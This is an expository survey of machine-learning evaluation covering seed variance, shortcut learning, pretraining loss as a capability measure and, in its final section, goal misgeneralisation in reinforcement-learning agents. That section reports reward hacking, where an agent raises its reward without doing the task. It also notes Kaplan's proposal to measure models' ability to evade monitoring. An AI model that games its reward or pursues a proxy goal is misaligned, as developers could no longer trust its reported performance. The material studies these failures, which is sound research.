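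More training did not remove the differences. In four matched runs, training for three epochs instead of one left the error on audiobooks unchanged but increased the seed's effect on the ethnicity gap by a factor of 1.2. More varied data reduced the differences. With 960 hours that included more difficult recordings, the seed had a larger effect than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. Quantity alone can't explain that improvement, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had made the seed's effect larger. The experiments used one family of models, only English recordings and few seeds, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

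### How stable are models across seeds?

On familiar inputs, the random seed can matter even less than test scores suggest. Jordan (2023, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The highest- and lowest-scoring runs were 1.4 points apart on the test set, but nearly all of that gap came from the test set's limited size. When Jordan split the test images in half, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of just 0.033 points. After 4 epochs instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.52 points, so training to convergence had made the runs almost equally accurate on inputs from the same source.

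Jordan then trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted test set. The seed's effect was more than seven times as large on the shifted images, but still far smaller than in the speech study. Jordan writes that nobody knows why distribution shift increases these differences.

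Language models trained from scratch also look stable on average. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting parameters and the composition of the batches. Benchmark accuracy was generally consistent within each size. Only two runs stood out, and both had shown sudden spikes in their loss, so in those cases a warning was visible in the training curves.

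The individual answers were less stable than the averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a question has four options and models choose each equally often, they agree by chance 25% of the time, and a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of questions. The models are small and often guess wrong, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Unlike HANS, the benchmarks were not designed to expose a particular shortcut, so stable averages here don't conflict with the BERT results.

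Fine-tuned models can also have nearly the same accuracy but answer individual questions differently. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five random seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85% and barely changed with the seed, yet two models typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions.

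Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the PolyPythias models token by token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities p and q that two models give to each possible next token s:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

The KL divergence between two models is zero when they make identical predictions. Suppose the correct word is A, and one model gives the words A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both models have a loss of 0.69, but the divergence between them is 0.42.

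During training, the models first grew more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart, because they began to use context in different ways. Their loss fell throughout, so they were improving while becoming less alike. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the models ended up further apart than before training, when their predictions had been nearly uniform. They agreed much more closely on common words and grammatical words such as "the".

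The comparison used five runs per model size and 4,662 tokens of English text. Larger models became similar again faster, so the differences may be smaller in models with more than 410 million parameters, which the study did not test.

### Shortcuts

Underspecification allows training to return a bad model, but it does not explain why training so often returns one that relies on the wrong feature. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a formal definition of the features involved. It splits each input into a core part x_c and a spurious part x_s. For a correct label y, a training source P and a source Q met in use,

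P(x_c | y) = Q(x_c | y), but P(x_s | y) ≠ Q(x_s | y)

A shortcut is a spurious feature that predicts the label in the training data. For example, if most trucks in the training photographs are white, the colour white is a shortcut for "truck". *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment in which, when the share of white trucks rose from 75% to 90%, measured accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

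Shortcuts also occur in data that nobody has manipulated. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small model got 89.4% right on SNLI, a data set for classifying how two sentences relate, when given both sentences. The same kind of model, trained on only the second sentence, still got 61.6% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not how much the model given both sentences relied on it.

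Gradient descent tends to pick up features that are easy to use before those that are more reliable. In a small example, the correct label y is +1 or −1, and the model predicts w_c x_c + w_s x_s. The core feature, x_c = 0.1y, always has the same sign as the label but is small. The shortcut, x_s, is ten times as large and equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. The loss is half the mean squared error, both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5. In the last column, the shortcut equals y in only 5% of examples.

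| Steps | w_c | w_s | Training loss | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.193 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.092 | 95% | 5% |
| 300 | 2.52 | 0.67 | 0.053 | 95% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 6.14 | 0.35 | 0.014 | 100% | 100% |

The first step raises the weight on the shortcut nine times as much as the weight on the core feature, because the shortcut's signal is stronger. After that, only the 5% of examples where the shortcut is wrong push the model towards the core feature, and progress is slow because that feature is faint. The model starts to get those examples right at step 674. Validation accuracy stays at 95% until then, so early stopping with any ordinary patience setting would return a model that depends on the shortcut. A tolerance of 0.0001 on the training loss would also stop training too soon, at around step 300.

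If the shortcut were right in every training example, training longer would not help. The weights would settle at 0.10 and 0.99 with zero loss, and the model would fail on every example where the shortcut was wrong.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on easy tasks, where one would expect the classifier to rely on the core feature. They identified two reasons why it may use a shortcut instead. Statistical skew comes from how many examples agree with the shortcut, and it slows training much as in the table. Geometric skew comes from how the examples are arranged, and it can leave the shortcut in use even in the solution that training eventually approaches. They also isolated both effects in neural networks trained on modified image data.

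The score on an ordinary validation or test set cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works as often there as in the training data. At step 300 in the example, the model's 5% error rate on held-out data is a correct estimate of its error rate on new data from the same source. All the errors are on inputs that contradict the shortcut, but, as with the rare medical condition, someone has to know which group to check to find this.

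How much a model relies on a shortcut can also depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT to score how similar two sentences are, then checked whether the models linked professions with women or men. All the models did about equally well on the ordinary test, but the correlation between those links and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

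### Does a higher test score still help?

There is strong evidence that a model's test score usually predicts its accuracy on new inputs. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original collection process as closely as possible. Accuracy on the new images differed substantially from accuracy on the old ones. But *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) recounts that a model's new score was almost perfectly predictable from its old one.

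Miller and colleagues looked for the same relation in other distribution shifts, using more than 3,000 models. They plotted accuracy on a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the models often lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted inputs) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. For the ImageNet replication, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between 219 models. For satellite images from later years, with models scored on the worst-performing region, it accounted for 98.4%. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it accounted for 88% among pretrained models and 54% among models trained from scratch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks stayed on the line throughout training, so stopping earlier or later only moved a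 model along it.

A simple mathematical model, in which each class is a round cloud of points in many dimensions, provides a partial explanation. The shift to unfamiliar inputs moves the clouds closer together, changes their spread and displaces them in a random direction. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a classifier uses, so the displacement hardly matters. The other two changes affect all classifiers in the same way. If the clouds move to 70% of their original distance from the centre and keep their spread, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%, and one with 99% falls to about 94.8%.

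This explanation also implies that the relation should fail when a shift changes a shortcut. Such a shift is not random with respect to the model, because it alters a feature the model relies on. Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions. Among models that detect cancer in tissue images, those with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new one. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

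A line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under a shift can fit very well across a wide range of models, even if models that differ only in their random seed have almost the same ordinary accuracy and still differ by several points under the shift. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models within a few tenths of a point of one another. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a good guide for choosing between a weak and a strong classifier on many shifts, but a poor one for choosing between two runs of the same classifier.

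### When better scores go with worse results

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that on several real data sets, models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy under distribution shift. The paper points out that in such cases, researchers who use ordinary accuracy to decide which models to study will never see the ones that are most accurate under shift, which helps explain why earlier surveys missed the pattern.

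Wrong labels are one possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that label noise can reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs when the inputs contain many nuisance features, which carry no information about the class. To fit a wrong label, a model has to put weight on these features. This may do little harm on familiar inputs, as in benign overfitting, but it can do much more when the nuisance features shift. They proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers under such a shift.

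Where the relation holds, researchers can also estimate accuracy without labels, because the rate at which models agree with one another follows the same line as their accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that this fails when the data contain shortcuts. Both relations then bend into a moon shape, with agreement above accuracy, so agreement overestimates accuracy.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the straight lines found by Miller and colleagues reflect the choice of benchmarks, because many popular ones do not include shifts that make a model's shortcut lead to wrong predictions. This is a fair objection to treating the line as a general law. But the benchmarks do include real changes of place, time and equipment, and the evidence from Miller and colleagues still holds for average accuracy on changes like those.

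A benchmark average can also hide inputs on which otherwise more accurate models do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a shifted test set for examples that models with higher ordinary accuracy are more likely to get wrong. These subsets sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 70% to 90% on 60% of the inputs but lowers it from 70% to 60% on the other 40%. Average accuracy still rises from 70% to 78%.

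Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. The researchers deliberately searched for such cases, so the range does not estimate how often typical new inputs will be affected.

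## Does a lower pretraining loss make a better language model?

A lower pretraining loss usually means a better language model, but it is a less reliable guide to how good the finished product will be, because developers change the model after pretraining. These changes can do more damage to a model that has pretrained for longer, and they can add abilities that the pretraining loss does not measure.

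### What log-perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Take the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each correct token, then average over the N tokens predicted:

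log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The three penalties are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.54. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 4.6, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens each time. If training doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.2, the log-perplexity would fall to 1.30.

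Log-perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. If the penalties on a passage add up to 100, the log-perplexity is 1.00 when the passage has 100 tokens and 1.11 when a different tokenizer cuts it into 90. The model predicts the passage equally well in both cases. Raw scores are therefore comparable only between models that use the same tokenizer on the same text.

Pretraining loss is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show which predictions improved. In a file of 1,000 tokens, ten might be the results of calculations. Raising the model's probability for those ten from 10% to 90% lowers the log-perplexity by 0.022. Raising its probability for the other 990 from 40% to 41% lowers it by 0.024. The second change therefore reduces the loss slightly more, even though only the first produces a model that can do the calculations.

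### Evidence that loss forecasts capability

In practice, as a language model's pretraining loss improves, its performance on other tasks tends to improve too. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared language models' losses on general text with their losses on other tasks, and found that the relation depended mainly on the pretraining data. Model size, training settings and the choice between a transformer and Mamba, a quite different kind of network, made little difference. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on many tasks, but equal losses are much weaker evidence of similar performance when the training data differ.

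Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested how well pretraining loss predicts the capability of finished models. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the log-perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one. He adjusted for differences between tokenizers and used only text written after the models' training data ended. He measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A linear formula based on log-perplexity and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. Because the formula also uses release date, that figure overstates how well loss alone predicts capability.

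An older paper, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), found that models could become better at downstream tasks when pretraining continued after the loss had converged, even with no visible change in loss. The improvement coincided with flatter minima, regions where the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. This resembles the delayed generalisation in grokking and suggests that convergence could be too early to stop training.

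### When longer pretraining makes the finished model worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in a model whose loss had not converged. They took published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations used to train models to act as assistants. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best instruction-following results and averaged three runs.

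Before fine-tuning, scores on every benchmark kept rising up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it had dropped to the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the drops here are modest. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best score before fine-tuning would have picked the last one and ended up with a worse assistant.

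The damage from longer pretraining depended on the task. For checkpoints fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores. But it also made these checkpoints lose more of their earlier knowledge and do worse on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

They saw no such decline in models with 7 billion parameters, tested up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be immune, or these may not have trained for long enough. OLMo-1B began to get worse at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. If that ratio determines when the decline begins, which nobody has established, the larger models would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens, which is more than the 15 trillion used to train Llama-3-8B, another open model.

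### Growing sensitivity to changes in the parameters

Springer and colleagues argue that pretraining makes a model better but also more fragile. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and a change of the same size does more damage to a model that has been pretrained for longer. The improvement from more pretraining outweighs this extra damage at first, but eventually the damage is greater.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints were not a clean test of this because they came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints had both seen more tokens and reached a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each model had its own schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero.

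They then added random noise to the parameters and measured perplexity again on web text. The same amount of noise increased perplexity more in models that had pretrained longer. As the pretraining budget grew, perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose. With more noise, it began to rise at a smaller budget. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

A two-layer linear network shows how a better model can be more fragile. Such a network multiplies its input by two matrices of weights in turn. Starting from small weights, it learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But noise in one layer passes through the weights of the other layer, so larger weights amplify it. In the proof, each new feature adds 2dγ²σ to the damage, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the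 size of the noise. The loss after noise therefore changes by

(2dγ² − σ) σ

Strong features are worth learning, but learning any feature weaker than 2dγ² raises the loss after noise. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5 and the task has four features, with strengths 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The table leaves out an amount of noise damage that is the same at every stage.

| Features learned | Loss before noise | Damage from noise | Loss after noise |
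|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.20 | 0 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The pretraining loss eventually falls to zero, but the network that performs best after being disturbed is the one that stopped training after learning two features. Springer and colleagues proved a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. They also proved that penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights can delay the decline in performance, but the model then learns the new task less well.

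The same trade-off applies in real fine-tuning, where a lower learning rate limits the damage but may also limit what the model learns. In the small models, Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for each new task. Even so, very long pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of the six tasks, and performance on the new task for two of them.

### Is the falling learning rate to blame?

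These experiments don't explain why sensitivity grows. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the growth to learning-rate decay during pretraining. Their argument depends on sharpness, which is how strongly the loss surface curves in its most curved direction.

For a single weight w with the loss (s/2)w², the sharpness is s and the gradient is sw, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηs)w. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started, so gradient descent can't stay in a region that sharp. The limit is a sharpness of 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, and 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. If training at the lower rate then moves into a region ten times as sharp, shifting the weight a given distance from the minimum raises the loss ten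 times as much.

In simple experiments, sharpness tends to rise during training to about 2/η and then hover there. Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved that this happens in large language models, because their training uses random batches and methods that adjust the step size for each parameter. Sharpness also takes too much computation to measure in large models, so the researchers instead added random noise to the parameters and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

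They did this for checkpoints of five language models. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had a learning rate that stayed constant for most of the run and then fell. In both, estimated sharpness was flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. They also fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3 and found that forgetting suddenly increased at the same point in pretraining.

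Pretraining runs usually end by lowering the learning rate, which produces the sharp final drop in loss but may also make the model more fragile.

The timing is strong evidence for a connection, but Rofin and colleagues say it is still a correlation, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters. Learning-rate decay may not be the whole cause. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, every model's learning rate fell to zero, yet models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. Both results could be explained if a longer schedule spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to grow.

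The learning rate also matters during fine-tuning, but in the opposite direction. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each at a range of learning rates, and compared the results at the same training loss. The models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lost more of their general ability on six tests, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the pretrained model. So models with the same fine-tuning loss can have forgotten different amounts, much as copies of BERT with equal test scores handled swapped words differently.

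If sharpness is the cause, keeping it low during pretraining should help. Several groups tested this in 2026:

- Yano and colleagues left out learning-rate decay altogether. Sharper models tended to do worse after fine-tuning, which favours skipping the decay even though the base model then has a higher loss.
- Watts and colleagues controlled sharpness directly and found less forgetting. One way to do so is sharpness-aware training, which computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, so that training favours regions where the loss stays low all around. Using a higher learning rate or a shorter decay is a simpler option.
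- Han, Bordt and colleagues, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that weight decay during pretraining makes a model easier to adapt later.

These results all suggest that a developer who plans to fine-tune a model should fine-tune several checkpoints and compare the resulting models, because the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best starting point.

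### Loss across generations of models

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should use log-perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. He thinks most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

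overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. In terms of the average probability for the correct token (a geometric mean), these losses correspond to 37%, 40%, 47% and about 50%.

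Small changes in that average can therefore accompany large changes in what models can do, but the curve does not show in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who objected that nobody had predicted this.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) is an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one year at the later rate.

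Loss across generations has therefore not levelled off, although for a long time it appeared to. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the flat stretch did not mean that pretraining was exhausted. The models also kept improving during that stretch, because OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through reasoning models and other training after pretraining.

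The sudden change in slope has several possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, part of the acceleration came from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once. The steep part of the curve also covers less than a year, a short period for projecting a trend.

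The way the loss was measured could explain part of the pattern. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges having little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code might exaggerate their progress. Ivanov's results make Ord's explanation less likely, at least for open models, because he got nearly the same results with web text, code and a mixture of other material.

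Broad capability scores did not show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation that METR researchers gave in a note of 5 December 2026. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Log-perplexity measures one prediction at a time, so it does not capture this skill. METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note received less review than its usual reports.

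### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to limits based on loss mainly because loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

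The table shows his comparison of OpenAI models, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports the same capability scores, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
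| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the losses of Claude and GPT models are not comparable.

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. However, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model, so lower loss still went with higher capability when later training was similar. Two models are not enough to establish a rule, but the comparison fits Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability, not an upper one.

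Ivanov estimated that open models' capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed log-perplexity, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their progress could have happened without any improvement in loss. If the same held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

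Developers could also manipulate the number. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its log-perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan adds that changes to training or to the test's format can change the score. He also says a cap might lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

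In Kaplan's examples, the loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect what the model learns afterwards. Nothing had gone wrong in pretraining, and a lower loss might still have given reinforcement learning a better starting point. Springer and colleagues found a different problem in OLMo-1B, where the last stretch of pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse, so even Kaplan's lower bound is only a tendency. They did not test reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether longer pretraining makes that stage less effective too.

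## What does a high, steady reward show about an agent's goal?

A high, steady reward shows that an agent's behaviour earns reward in the situations it met during training. An agent's goal here means the outcome its behaviour reliably brings about, with no claim about its internal workings. The reward does not show which goal the agent will pursue in other situations, because agents with different goals can earn the same reward in training. It also does not show that the reward measured what the developers wanted.

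Reinforcement learning makes actions that earn reward more likely. The part of the agent that chooses actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is its return. When the agent is a language model, each action is a token, an episode is often one complete answer, and a program or another model grades it.

Even if the reward is correct, the agent may learn a proxy goal, which earns the same reward as the intended goal in nearly all training situations but differs from it elsewhere. This is called goal misgeneralisation. If the reward is a flawed measure of the task, the agent can raise it without doing the task any better. This is called reward hacking, and it can spread to behaviour outside the original task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*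 that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward in the new situation, while an agent that hacks its reward scores highly. Measuring the same reward in new situations can therefore expose goal misgeneralisation, but not reward hacking.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game for testing how well agents generalise. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of a level, with obstacles between it and a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many different ones as it needs.

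Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always next to the right-hand wall, then tested them on levels where it was placed at random somewhere they could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. In every training level, moving right had earned the same reward as going to the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

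A success rate alone can hide this failure. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin ran into it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could be because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than because it was trying to get the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. However, the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a coin made no clear difference to those estimates. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same correct reward.

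When the coin lay in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large region.

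Sometimes the reward underspecifies the goal and does not determine which possible goal is the proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the developers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

### What the wrong goal costs during training

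Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, showed when training can distinguish a proxy goal from the true one. They call a level proxy-distinguishing if at least one of the best ways to pursue the proxy goal earns less than the maximum return for the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every best way to pursue the proxy is also a best way to pursue the true goal, so training there never penalises the proxy.

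Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

loss in average training return ≤ α

Pursuing the wrong goal lowers the agent's average reward by at most 0.001 in training if one level in 1,000 distinguishes the two goals, but by up to 0.5 in use if half the levels it meets there do.

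A loss of 0.001 is too small to see in a typical reward curve. For an agent that succeeds in 95% of episodes, developers would need about 47,500 test episodes just to reduce the standard error to 0.001. The curves for the right and wrong goals would look equally high and flat.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this into a theorem about approximate training, which stops within a small distance ε of the best average return. Suppose a share β of the levels in use are distinguishing levels, and some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses more than C on each of them. If α ≤ ε, training could return at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls more than βC short of the best true return. With α and ε both 0.001, β = 0.5 and C = 0.8, the shortfall is more than 0.4.

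The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Whether training finds it depends on which goal the network learns more easily. Longer training can help only if some training levels are distinguishing. If α is zero, as in the original CoinRun experiment, pursuing the wrong goal does not reduce the training reward, so even a perfectly optimised policy may pursue it.

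### Training where the agent does worst

One remedy is to give more weight in training to the rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead minimises the agent's highest regret, where regret on a level is the best possible return minus the agent's return. A second algorithm, the adversary, searches for levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores a coin that has moved, the adversary selects more levels with moved coins, and pursuing the wrong goal then reduces the agent's return by up to 1 per level instead of 0.001 on average.

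Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best true return, for any mix of the levels available to the adversary. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, though a weaker version holds when it can't.

They tested this in three maze games:

- In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner.
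- In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish.
- In the last, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Chests usually outnumber keys in training, but keys outnumber chests in the test.

With standard training, agents pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general safety threshold. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods already led agents to pursue the true goal at 1%. The strongest method worked in every game at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

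But that method used the exact best return for each level, which developers usually don't know. When it instead estimated regret from the highest return achieved so far, it did worse than standard training in the key game. High returns were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates were misleading. All the methods also need a correct reward on the rare levels and an adversary that can find or create them.

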